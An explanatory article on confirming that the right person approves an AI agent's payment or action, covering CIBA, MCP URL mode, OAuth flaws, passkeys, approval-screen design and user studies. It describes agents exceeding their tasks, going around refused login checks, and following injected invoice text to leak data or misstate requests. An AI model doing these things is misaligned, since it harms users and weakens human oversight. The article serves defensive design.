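Auth0's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* explains that the server doesn't save the user's consent, so the user must answer each request, even if they have approved the same scope before. This fixes one weakness of the ordinary code flow, where the server may skip the consent page on a repeat visit. But the token can still outlast the action. The access token in Auth0's sample email response is valid for 86,400 seconds, or one day.

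Auth0 also limits volume, sending one user no more than five requests a minute. Each customer account can create 500 requests a minute and have 5,000 pending, and expired requests may count towards the pending limit for up to 24 hours. A malfunctioning agent that sent one absent person five requests a minute could therefore reach the whole company's pending limit in under 17 hours.

When a request fails, the error returned to the client may not show whether the person refused it or it expired. CIBA defines a separate error for each case, but Auth0's sample response uses "access_denied" with a description that covers both. An agent that can't distinguish them might ask Dana again about a payment she has already refused.

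### WSO2

In WSO2's tutorial, an investor's agent watches the stock market all night. At 3 a.m. a stock's price falls sharply and the agent tries to buy, but any trade above $1,000 needs approval. The agent's own token only lets it read prices, so the trading server rejects the order. The agent then starts a CIBA request, and the investor gets an email describing the trade.

The investor is asleep, and the request expires after 120 seconds. The tutorial warns that the email may take 10 to 30 seconds to arrive. In its sample log, the agent waits up to 300 seconds, well after the request has expired. WSO2's *Configure CIBA grant* gives 120 seconds as the default and suggests a longer period for email and text messages. An agent that works overnight needs requests that stay valid for hours. That delay is easier to accept for an invoice than for a trade, because a price from 3 a.m. may be out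 of date by morning.

If the investor approves in time, the agent receives a token whose "sub" field identifies the investor and whose "act" field identifies the agent acting for them. The trading server can then attribute the purchase to the investor and record which agent made it.

The token also carries the general permission to trade and lasts an hour. The tutorial's server checks for that permission before each purchase, but doesn't check that the number of shares and the price match what the investor approved. If the server works as described, one approval would let the agent keep buying until the token expired.

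Besides email and text messages, WSO2 offers an "external" channel, in which the server returns the approval link to the client and the client has to deliver it to the user. The user still signs in and decides on WSO2's page, so this works much like MCP's URL mode. However, it loses CIBA's main advantage for an agent, which is that the server contacts the person itself. A client can request this channel if the administrator has enabled it, so a company that doesn't trust its agents to deliver links should leave it off.

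### Choosing a flow

Kasselman and colleagues prefer CIBA to the device grant when the client can identify the user and the server can reach them. They advise against both when the user would start and approve the request on the same device. If Dana is chatting on the phone that would receive the prompt, URL mode is better.

They also describe an arrangement familiar from banking, in which the server sends a code to the phone and the person types it into the first device. This works poorly for agents because Dana would have to type the code into the chat, so her approval would pass through the AI client again.

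In CIBA, the client always starts the process. The draft specification *openid-deferred-token-response* (2026) covers cases where the person starts it in a browser and the client receives the result later, even if the browser session has closed. That could suit a payment that needs a day of further checks after Dana has signed in.

| | Authorization code flow | Device grant | CIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
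| Who starts it? | The client, usually while the person is using it | The client, preferably when the person asks it to | The client, at any time |
| Who contacts the person? | The client, by opening a browser | The client, by showing an address and a code | The authorization server, by push, email or text message |
| What links the two devices? | Usually there is only one device, and the browser carries the answer back | The user code, which the person enters on the second device | The hint identifies the person, and a binding message can identify the request |
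| What does the client learn? | An authorization code to exchange for a token, or an error | Whether the request is pending, refused or expired, or a token | The same as in the device grant, plus an ID token naming the person who approved |

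## How does the page know that the right person is approving?

Anyone who has the address of an approval page can open it. Dana's AI client has it, her mail provider may too, and she might forward it to a colleague. Before the payment service counts a click as approval of the $1,200, it must check who opened the page, whether the request came from that person's own assistant, and whether that person is at the screen now.

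A session cookie shows only who opened the page, and only indirectly, because it identifies a browser. Suppose Dana's assistant makes a request, and her colleague Lee opens the link while signed in as Lee. The cookie correctly identifies Lee, but the request is Dana's. Or suppose Dana signed in this morning and left her laptop open in a meeting room. The cookie matches the request, but someone else may be clicking.

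### Alice and Bob

Model Context Protocol illustrates the danger of skipping the second check with an example about connecting an outside service, such as Dana's accounting software.

1. Alice and Bob both use the same honest MCP server. Alice's assistant asks for something that needs data from an outside company, so the server creates a link to that company's consent page.

2. Alice's client shows her the link. She doesn't open it, but gets Bob to open it instead.

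3. Bob signs in at the outside company and allows access, thinking that he is connecting his own account.

4. The company sends Bob's browser back to the MCP server with an authorization code. The server recognises the request as Alice's, exchanges the code for a token, and stores the token under Alice's identity.

Alice's assistant can now use Bob's account at the outside company. Every page that Bob saw was genuine, and the company authenticated him correctly. But the MCP server failed to check that the person who finished the request had also started it.

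OAuth's state value normally catches this kind of mix-up, but it can't here. A client is supposed to tie the value to the browser session in which the flow began. This flow began with a tool call, before any browser had contacted the server, so the server could tie the value only to Alice's request. Bob's browser returns that same value, so the check passes.

On a payment page, the same mistake would let Lee's assistant order a payment and Dana's click release it.

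### Comparing two subject identifiers

The protocol requires the server to make sure that the same person starts and completes the flow. In its example, the "connect" page checks this before it redirects the browser.

The comparison uses the *subject identifier*, a string by which an authorization server refers to one person. When the tool call arrives, the MCP server validates the access token and reads the identifier from its `sub` field. It stores this with the pending request. When a browser opens the connect page, the cookie leads the server to a session, which holds the identifier of whoever signed in. The server continues only if

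(issuer, subject) behind the token = (issuer, subject) behind the cookie

The comparison includes the issuer, which is the authorization server that assigned the identifier, because two authorization servers might use the same string for different people. In the example, the link leads to a request with Alice's identifier, but Bob's cookie leads to his own, so the page stops him before he can grant anything. If nobody is signed in, the page requires a login before making the comparison.

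Some authorization servers protect privacy by giving one person a different identifier at each service, as *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) recommends. The payment service therefore can't match one of its own identifiers against one from the accounting company. It must compare two identifiers that were both meant for it.

Both identifiers must come from sources that neither the agent nor the sender of the link can change. Model Context Protocol requires the check to work even if an attacker edits the address. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from a company that sells login services, takes the user's identity from the verified token and never from a tool's arguments, because an agent could impersonate another user by changing those arguments. Its approval page also gives the same "not found" answer for a request that doesn't exist and for one that belongs to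 someone else, so a stranger who tries links can't tell which requests exist.

A connect page needs a further check after it redirects the browser, because Alice could pass the comparison herself and then send Bob the address of the outside company's consent page. Alice's browser already has a session with the MCP server by then, so the server can tie the state value to that session as usual and reject the answer when it arrives from Bob's browser. With a payment page, Dana decides on the page itself, so the service only has to repeat the comparison when she submits the form.

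### Servers without a web login

Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have no website where people sign in. The protocol requires these servers to identify the person in another way, but doesn't specify one.

The server can often use the authorization server that issued the AI client's token to identify the approver. The page sends the browser there to log in, receives an ID token, and compares its subject with the one stored for the request. Alternatively, the server can use CIBA, which authenticates the approver on their own phone.

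Having the person type a code from the chat into the page would show only that they had received the code, and Alice could send it to Bob along with the link.

In AAuth, the draft protocol in which a person server handles consent, Hardt requires that server to authenticate the approver before it acts on a consent or a refusal. A session cookie or a signed request from an authenticated person is enough. It makes sense to cover refusals, because a stranger who could refuse Dana's payments could disrupt her business. Hardt exempts a server that only programs on the same computer can reach, provided the operating system controls who has access to it.

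### The OAuth flaw of 2009

OAuth once had much the same flaw. In OAuth 1.0, the client obtained a *request token* from the service that held the user's data, sent the user to that service to approve the token, and then exchanged the approved token for access.

CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) quotes the official advisory on the flaw. An attacker could start the OAuth approval process from an account at an honest client, save the address of the approval page, and persuade a victim to open it. The victim saw the real approval page, which named the real client. After the victim approved, the attacker used the saved request token to finish the process and reach the victim's data through the client. According to the advisory, the victim had no way to detect the attack.

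Twitter switched off its OAuth service in response. Payne (2009), in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth*, explained that Twitter, Yahoo!, Google, Netflix and others had agreed to keep the flaw secret while they prepared a fix. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison called the flaw a "show-stopper" and advised people not to start an OAuth flow from an untrusted location (Willison (2009)). A corrected version of the standard, Revision A, followed on June 24.

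*The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) describes the fix. After the person approves, the server generates an unguessable verification code and sends it to the client through that person's browser. The client can't get access without the code. The attacker still has the request token, but the code goes to the victim's browser. The client also has to declare its return address in its first, authenticated request, so an attacker can't redirect the code by editing the link.

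The repair still depends on the client. When the victim's browser arrives with the code, the client must detect that a different browser started the request. If it adds the code to the attacker's unfinished request instead, the attack still succeeds. Clients without a return address are also more exposed, because the server displays the code for the person to copy into the client, and an attacker may be able to persuade the victim to share it.

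Software was slow to adopt the change. In January 2010, Hedlund reported in *Confused about OAuth 1.0 vs 1.0a and Twitter API docs* having checked other code examples and found none that supported the verification code. More than seven years after the repair, SimpleSAMLphp's *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow* (2016) disclosed that a library in the SimpleSAMLphp login software had never adopted Revision A.

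Today's authorization code serves a similar purpose to the verification code, because it also passes through the approver's browser. In URL mode, the browser carries nothing back to the AI client, so the server has to compare identities instead.

### Fresh authentication

If the subjects match, the browser is signed in as Dana. But many sites keep people signed in for days, so she may not have touched that browser since last week. OpenID Connect, the standard that adds login to OAuth, has fields for requesting and reporting a more recent login:

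- `max_age` is the longest time, in seconds, that may have passed since the person last actively logged in.
- `auth_time` is the time of that login, as recorded in the token.
- `acr_values` lists acceptable kinds of authentication in order of preference. The token reports the kind that took place in a field called `acr`.

The service accepts the login if

current time − auth_time ≤ max_age

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives a sample token that the server issued two seconds after the user logged in and that expires 2,800 seconds later. If the payment service requires a login from the last 300 seconds, it will accept this token for about five minutes and refuse it for the remaining 42, although the token is still valid. Renewing the token doesn't help, because renewal leaves `auth_time`, the recorded login time, unchanged. To update it,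 the person has to log in again by responding to a prompt, and the server can't just recognise a cookie instead.

WorkOS's *RFC 9470 explained* (2026) describes `max_age` as a requirement but `acr_values` as only a request. In ordinary OpenID Connect, the server may try to provide the requested kind of authentication and then report what it achieved in the `acr` field, which the payment service must read. The `acr` values have no universal ranking, so the service and the authorization server have to agree on what each one means.

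RFC 9470, Bertocci and Campbell's step-up authentication protocol, lets a service demand a more recent or stronger login in the middle of a task. If the login behind a token is too old, the service rejects the request with the error "insufficient_user_authentication" and gives the maximum login age it accepts as `max_age`. The client sends the person's browser to the authorization server with the same value. The person logs in again, and the client repeats its request with a new token. If the authorization server can't provide the kind of login requested, it should return an error, because the service would reject an inadequate token and the client would have to repeat the process.

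Step-up alone isn't enough for Dana's payment, because it gives the AI client the fresh token. The token shows that she logged in a moment ago, but not that she agreed to pay this supplier. The assistant could use it for a different payment during the next five minutes. The payment service should therefore ask for the fresh login on its approval page and keep the result in its own records.

### Support in AI clients

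Few AI clients could carry out the RFC 9470 procedure. The Model Context Protocol doesn't list the standard among those its authorization rules are based on. Those rules include a "step-up authorization flow", but it deals with missing permissions, not with logging in again. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) warns against confusing the two. When a login is too old, an agent that responds by requesting broader permissions gains power just when the user may no longer be watching.

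WorkOS wrote in August 2026 that very few MCP clients could handle a demand for fresh authentication during a session. A client that doesn't recognize the error is likely to pass it to the model as a generic failure, and the model may try another way to do the job. WorkOS's own login endpoint for MCP clients had no documented `max_age` option. Even requests for additional permissions don't work in every client. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the only way to grant a missing permission was to log out completely and start again.

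WorkOS's tutorial therefore puts the check on the approval page, which needs no special support from the client. When the page opens, it checks `auth_time` and sends the person to log in again if their last login was too long ago or `auth_time` is missing. The server repeats the check when the person clicks "Approve", because the tab might have been open for a long time. Only this second check protects the action, since the first just determines what the page displays.

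The tutorial requires a login within the last 120 seconds to replace secret keys or invite an administrator, and sets the limit to zero for deleting an environment. A limit of zero needs care because a few seconds always pass between the login and the click. A service that wants a new login for every payment can send `max_age=0` to the authorization server, then check that `auth_time` is later than the time the page sent the person to log in.

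MCP prohibits using URL mode in place of its own authorization flow, so it's not entirely clear whether a server may use URL mode to ask for a fresh login. WorkOS considers confirmation by an already authorized user to be different, but notes that the rules don't clearly define the distinction.

### Passkeys

A recent login is only as reliable as the login method. Dana could type a password into a fake page, or tell it to a caller who claims to be from the bank. A passkey avoids both problems because she has nothing to type or repeat.

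A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys created for one website. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays on Dana's device or in her password manager. When she logs in, the site sends a random challenge. The browser adds the page's *origin*, which includes its domain name, and her device signs both. The site accepts the signature only if it covers the latest challenge and the site's own origin.

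A fake payment page on another domain can't obtain a usable signature, because the browser won't offer it a passkey that belongs to the real site. This doesn't help in the Alice and Bob case, where Bob is on the real site and his passkey works, so the server still has to compare subjects.

The signed response also records what the person did. *User presence* means that someone interacted with the device, for example by touching a security key plugged into a laptop. *User verification* means that the device also checked a PIN, fingerprint or face. If Dana leaves her key in the laptop, anyone at her desk can touch it, so presence alone is weak evidence that she approved a $1,200 payment.

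The payment service should set user verification to "required", because the default, "preferred", lets a device respond without verifying the user. The service should also check the response to confirm that verification took place. Even then, it relies on the device's result. It never receives the fingerprint, and it can't distinguish Dana from a relative who knows her PIN.

### NIST's rules for out-of-band devices

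Many services use the person's phone to confirm a login. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) call a phone used this way an out-of-band authenticator, and require it to communicate with the service over a separate channel from the session the person is logging in to. Both channels may end on the same device if it doesn't leak information between them without the person's participation.

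The person must carry a secret from one channel to the other. Dana might copy a code from her phone into the login page, or scan a QR code on the login page with her phone. NIST no longer accepts a simpler method, in which each screen shows a code and the person taps "Approve" if the codes match. People tend to approve without comparing, and attackers have exploited this by sending prompts until the victim gives in. Picking the right code from a short list isn't enough either, because the person might guess it.

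The secret must be random, have at least six digits and work only once. The login must finish within ten minutes. A service that uses short codes must limit failed attempts, and sending a new code must not reset the count. NIST prohibits e-mail as the second channel because a password alone may open the mailbox and others may intercept or reroute messages. Even a method that follows all these rules isn't phishing-resistant, since a fake site can collect the code and pass it on.

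A CIBA prompt that Dana only compares and approves looks a lot like the method NIST dropped. But when she is on the train and her assistant is working alone, she has no second screen to copy a code from or to.

However, NIST's rules govern logging in, and a payment service can notify Dana of a waiting payment separately. It can e-mail her the link if the page it opens then authenticates her properly, for instance with a passkey. The payment itself can wait all evening, because the ten-minute limit applies only to an out-of-band login that has begun.

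### Protecting the approval form

Even when Dana's identity and login are in order, a page from another website, open in another tab, may make her browser submit the approval form. This attack is called *cross-site request forgery*. The browser may attach her cookie automatically, and the payment service then finds the right subject and a recent login. Hammer-Lahav warned in 2010 that such attacks on approval pages could give an attacker access without the user's consent.

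The usual defence is a random value that the server puts in the form and ties to Dana's session and this payment. Other sites can't read the page, so they can't supply the value. The server should also check the Origin header, in which the browser identifies the site that submitted the form. Opening a link should never be enough to record an approval, since mail scanners and link previews open links too.

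The SameSite cookie setting gives further protection. With the value `Lax`, the browser sends the cookie when Dana follows a link from another site, but withholds it when another site submits a form. With `Strict`, the browser withholds it in both cases, so the page would treat Dana as signed out if she followed the link from a chat application in her browser.

*Clickjacking* needs a different defence. A hostile site loads the real approval page in an invisible frame and lines it up with a harmless-looking button. Dana clicks the visible button, but her click lands on "Approve". The random value doesn't help, because the real form contains it. In 2010, Hammer-Lahav knew of no complete defence and suggested partial ones, such as scripts that break out of frames or asking for the password again. Browsers now support a header, `Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'`, that stops other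 pages from framing the approval page. The older `X-Frame-Options: DENY` has the same effect.

None of this stops a malicious script that runs inside the approval page. The page may display text from the invoice or the agent, and a careless server could let the browser run part of that text as code. Hardt requires servers to sanitise all such text before they display it.

### When two people must be involved

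Suppose Dana's firm has a rule that nobody may approve their own payment above $1,000. The service must now check that the subject behind the cookie differs from, rather than matches, the subject behind the token. It must also check that the subject behind the cookie is on the firm's list of approvers. Without the list, anyone else with an account could approve the payment.

For this purpose, the service has to treat an order from Dana's assistant as an order from Dana. Otherwise she could tell the assistant to order a payment and then approve it herself. The service therefore has to identify whose agent placed the order.

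Hardt's AAuth makes this possible by requiring the person server to associate each agent with exactly one person, usually when that person first authorizes it. The consent page should make clear that a new agent is being enrolled and show its provider's name and logo. Nobody else can claim the agent afterwards. If Dana leaves the firm, the server must revoke the association before it creates a new one. Hardt wants every action to lead back to one accountable person, and wants to prevent anyone from using another person's consent through a shared agent. If Dana's whole office shared one assistant under a single login, the payment service couldn't tell whether Dana or Lee had ordered the payment, and couldn't enforce the firm's rule.

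URL mode is a poor fit for two-person approval because it opens the page for Dana, but Lee makes the decision. The payment service can instead contact Lee through CIBA, identifying Lee with a hint from the firm's list.

The comparison also fails if Dana has two accounts, because she would then have two subject identifiers. AAuth's tokens wouldn't reveal that both belong to her. Hardt explains that the tokens show the same entity has returned but don't establish anyone's legal identity. The firm has to link each account to an employee when it draws up the list of approvers. It should also require a second person to approve changes to the list, or Dana could add another of her own accounts and use it to approve the payment.

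## What must the approval screen show, and do people read it?

Dana has opened the payment service's page and logged in with her passkey, so the service has verified who is deciding. She is on a train on a Friday evening and hasn't seen the invoice. Nearly everything she knows about the payment came from her assistant, which may have misread the invoice or followed false text inside it, so the page must give her enough information to judge the payment without relying on the chat.

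An ordinary OAuth consent page, with a line such as "Allow assistant to access payments", would not show the user the amount or recipient of the payment.

### A screen for Dana's payment

One way to work out the contents is to list the reasons Dana might have for refusing. The request might come from a program she doesn't recognise. The amount or the payee might be wrong, the money might come out of the wrong account, or somebody might have paid the invoice already. The permission might outlast the payment. She can catch each of these problems only if the page shows the relevant fact. With invented details filled in, a full screen might look like this beside a poor one:

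| What Dana needs to know | Poor screen | Full screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | "Assistant" | Your assistant, through the chat application you connected on 6 November |
| For whom? | Nothing | You, Dana, on behalf of your firm |
| What will happen? | "Access payments" | One payment of $1,200.00 |
| Who gets the money? | Nothing | Northgate Paper, account 0417 7732 90. You have paid this account six times since March. |
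| Where does the money come from? | "Payments" | The firm's main account, ending 208 |
| What is it for? | Nothing | Invoice 4471, not paid before. It matches purchase order 318 in your accounting software. |
| How long does the permission last? | Nothing | This payment only. The request expires at 11 p.m. today. |
| Can she undo it? | Nothing | No. The money leaves at once and we cannot recall it. |
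| Why does the assistant want it? | Nothing | From the assistant, not checked by us: "This invoice is due on Monday." |
| How can she refuse? | Only by closing the page, since the one button is "Allow" | Two buttons of equal size, "Pay $1,200.00" and "Refuse", and a link, "I didn't expect this" |

The amount and account number on the full screen come straight from the pending payment order. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), the draft protocol for confirming agents' actions, takes the same approach. In its example, an airline supplies the operation, the name and value of each parameter, and an explanation in the user's preferred language, such as "the overnight flight from EWR to MAD". The values are the ones that will appear in the booking request. The airline signs the whole object, so nobody can change it on the way to the server that displays it.

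Some of the most useful lines come from outside the payment order. Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so Dana learns very little from the number alone and much more from the six earlier payments. If the invoice had carried a new account number, the line about earlier payments would show that she had never paid this account and that her last payment to Northgate Paper went to a different one. The service should then move that warning to the top of the page.

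The order of the lines matters because people don't look at every line. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 users of cryptocurrency wallets, programs that ask their owners to approve transactions. 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at the expiry time. Most readers will probably miss a duration shown in a separate field near the bottom of the page. "One payment of $1,200.00" puts the limit on the same line as the amount, where most people already look.

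The line about undoing the payment addresses a concern that software practitioners also raised in interviews and a survey. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that they cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. To work out what happened, Dana needs a record she can find later, including for payments she refused.

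The purchase order and the words "not paid before" help Dana catch actions that are wrong for reasons no description of the action can reveal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Text hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the action is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file earlier. Similarly, if the agent tried to pay invoice 4471 a second time, Dana would see the correct supplier, account and amount, and only the payment history would reveal the duplicate.

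Refusing should be as easy as approving, and Dana should know what happens if she refuses. Here, no money would be sent and the assistant would stay connected. The third choice, "I didn't expect this", is for a request that makes no sense to her. Choosing it could suspend the assistant's access and alert the firm, which would be excessive if she only wanted to pay next week.

All this is far too long for a CIBA binding message, so the notification on Dana's phone should lead to the full page.

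### Text from the service and text from the agent

Hardt's AAuth draft divides the text on a consent page by who wrote it. *Resource-asserted* text comes from the party that will carry out the request, here the payment service, and includes the service's name and its description of each permission. *Agent-asserted* text comes from the agent requesting the permission and includes its reason for asking, its answers to questions, and its description of the device it runs on. The agent chooses this wording and benefits if Dana believes it.

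Under the draft, the person server must make the two kinds of text look different and attribute the agent's text to the agent. It also must not base a decision on the agent's text alone if the resource has described the same operation.

Sanitising the agent's text keeps code out of the page but doesn't remove false statements. If the assistant's reason reads "This confirms a refund, and no money will leave your account", it reaches Dana unchanged because it contains no code. Filtering out false statements would require knowing the truth about every possible request. Hardt therefore relies on attribution, and warns that if a page gives both texts the same weight, the agent gets an equal say in how its own request is described.

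Hardt recommends showing the agent's text on the page, although the page could omit it. Showing it is useful because the payment service can show where the money is going, but only the agent can explain its reason for requesting the payment tonight. AAuth also lets the person ask about the stated reason. The person server passes the question to the agent and displays the reply. The draft recommends a limit of five rounds.

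Those replies are agent-asserted too. If Dana asks why the supplier's account number is new, the assistant may answer that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant may have read that in the same fraudulent invoice that gave the new account number. She would learn more by calling the supplier on a phone number she already had.

A careless service can present the assistant's text as its own. The assistant's payment order contains a payee name as well as an account number. If the service displays the name in its own typeface, Dana will assume the service has verified it. The service can confirm the account number because it will send the money there, but it can confirm the name only if it has checked that the account belongs to Northgate Paper, for instance against a payee record that Dana herself set up. Otherwise, the screen should label the name "Name given by the assistant".

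### What you see is what you sign

An approval is worth little if Dana reads one thing and authorises another. The principle that a person should see exactly what their signature covers is called *what you see is what you sign*. Landrock and Pedersen used the phrase in the title of a 1998 paper. *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (Haupert and Gabert, 2019) describes its use in a popular way of confirming bank transfers. The customer enters a transfer on a computer, and a second device shows the payee and amount and supplies a one-time code. If malicious software on the computer changes the account number, the changed number appears on the second device, where the customer can spot it.

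A passkey can sign a payment, but it doesn't show the user what is being signed. When Dana clicks "Pay $1,200.00", her phone asks for her fingerprint and signs the challenge that the payment service sent. The service can calculate that challenge from the payment order, so that the signature covers the exact amount and account. But the phone doesn't show her the challenge, which she couldn't read anyway, so she relies on the web page for the payment details. If a malicious browser extension changed the account number on the page, she would sign a payment to a different account from the one she saw, and the signature would still be valid.

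In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out this limit. They tested 15 language models as approvers, but no people. The models' detection of bad requests rose from 0.30 to 0.98 when trusted code, rather than the agent, drew the approval cards.

A second screen can fill the gap left by the passkey if the user reads it. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) describes a login and payment scheme in which the user confirms each transaction on an additional device. Its formal analysis shows that the scheme stays secure when an attacker controls one of the two devices, assuming the user compares the transaction details. Without that comparison, an attacker who controls the first device can change the payment, and the user will confirm it on the second. The scheme still resists an attacker who controls only the additional device and steals passwords or uses phishing.

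### Bank customers and altered account numbers

Long before AI agents could order payments, researchers tested whether people make this comparison. The results are old, but they measure what people did, not just what they said they did.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) reports an early experiment with 92 participants, most of them students. Haupert (2019) summarises it in a dissertation on mobile banking, *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung*. Participants made ten transfers on a mock banking site, knowing the study was about security. They received the transfer details and code by e-mail instead of the text message a bank would send. In two of the transfers, the researchers changed the eight-digit account number. When they changed one digit, 61% of participants missed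 it, and when they changed five, 21% did. Because some people dropped out, only 75 faced the first change and 53 the second.

Haupert also describes a 2016 laboratory study by Hartl and Schmuntzsch in which 25 people each made three transfers, all of which were attacked. Participants missed 71% of the attacks. Half failed to check the account number and 39% failed to check the amount.

Haupert's own study gave worse results. It used 100 employees of an IT company, who believed they were judging the convenience of different confirmation methods. Each paid two invoices on a mock banking site and confirmed the second with the method they used at their own bank. During the second payment, a browser extension replaced the payee's account number with one that differed in 16 of 22 characters. The false number appeared on both the second device and the computer's confirmation page, so only the invoice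 still showed the right one. Of the 100 participants, 82 let the payment through.

Most participants checked nothing, according to Haupert and Gabert. Many others compared the device with the computer screen, which showed the same false number. Some real banks encouraged this comparison by repeating the transfer details on the confirmation page. One German savings bank did so for only some of its confirmation methods.

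Carelessness alone does not explain the difference between 21% and 82%. AlZomai's participants expected trouble, while Haupert's did not and also saw a misleading screen. Haupert's participants had no money at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at home. But they worked in IT, and participants with a technical background were less likely to be fooled.

Dana could easily make the same mistake. If someone has altered the supplier's invoice, the assistant will copy the false account number into both the chat and the payment order. The invoice, the chat and the approval page will then all show the same number, so comparing them won't reveal the error. She needs to check the number against a record that neither the invoice nor the assistant could have affected, such as her earlier payments. The payment service holds that record and can compare every digit itself, so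 it should do the check instead of relying on Dana to do it on a train.

### Understanding permissions and acting on them

A 2012 study by Felt and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions that Android listed when they installed an app. This evidence is also dated.

More recent work suggests that understanding isn't always the obstacle. *OAuthHub* (2026) asked people about the OAuth permissions requested by three applications. When asked directly, 91% to 97% understood that granting the permissions would give the application full access to their personal data in the connected account. They were also more willing to approve a version limited to what the application needed. But the researchers had drawn their attention to the question, so the result can't show how many people would have read the screen while trying to join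 a video call.

People also agree to things they haven't understood. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 293 parents who were considering a learning app for their children. They read its privacy policy in one of six designs and took a quiz on it. In three designs, anyone who scored below 80% had to review the policy and retake the quiz. In the other three, 97.3% of those who scored below 80% consented anyway. A privacy policy is longer than a payment screen and its consequences are more remote, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but the result does show that a click on "I agree" is weak evidence that the person understood what they agreed to.

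People may accept a risk even when they notice it. Qin and Duan showed 30 people simulated wallet requests and asked whether they would sign. A request for permission to spend an unlimited amount got the highest risk rating of eight tasks, 4.33 out of 5, while a request with an ordinary limit got 2.93. Yet 40% said they would sign the unlimited request, compared with 43% for the limited one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a warning alone may not change many decisions.

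In Qin and Duan's main experiment, the 128 participants were better at detecting risky requests, and needed less mental effort, with a prototype that translated each request into plain language than with an ordinary wallet screen.

### People approving agents' actions

Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked directly at people supervising AI agents. Their estimates of how many bad requests people catch differ widely, mostly because the studies put people in very different situations.

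Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four approval screens. Every participant made 12 decisions, half on requests that broke the user's instructions. The table below lists the screens in order, from least help to most.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
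| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen would show a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The statement wouldn't be labeled a violation, so the approver would have to compare it with the original instruction, "summary totals only", shown on the same screen. The approver could also open the log entries it was based on.

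Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of the consequence statement over the full log is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the plausible range ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. The statement also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

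The result still supports a full screen over a short description for Dana's payment, although people took about twice as long with the full screen and refused somewhat more legitimate requests. Seventeen extra seconds is easy to accept for a $1,200 payment, but would be harder to accept for each of the hundred commands that a coding agent might run in an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found much worse results for coding. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

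In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Attention may not explain all of this difference, since a plan is easier to judge than a single command and people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

The contrast with Hossain and colleagues is probably real, even though Anthropic sells the automatic check it compared with human review and its testers weren't protecting their own work. Hossain's volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were bad, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get a coding job done when one bad prompt turned up among many harmless ones. Dana's case resembles both, because she briefly gives the payment page her full attention, but almost every payment she has seen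 on it was genuine.

Yan (2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, 11 that the assigned tasks required and 7 that went beyond them.

Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. The rate varied widely by action. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass, and 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, because a person can welcome help they didn't ask for. Yan's figures therefore measure how far people let an agent exceed its task rather than how often they miss an attack.

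Another group first set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make most of the decisions during the day. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, but when asked, they approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

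Yan's study can't establish why, because it compares approvals only for actions that people had chosen to be asked about, and it recruited some of the rule-setting group separately to get enough participants. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already made the important decisions. Participants in all the groups reported a high sense of control, so how safe a person feels is a poor guide to how well a permission screen works.

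### Does asking less often help?

These results support South's objection that people who face too many requests will start approving them by reflex, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The drop from 17% to 5% over a session is good evidence for it. But even when the figure was 17% and testers had seen few prompts, most of them approved the dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't be the whole explanation, and fewer prompts alone won't make people careful.

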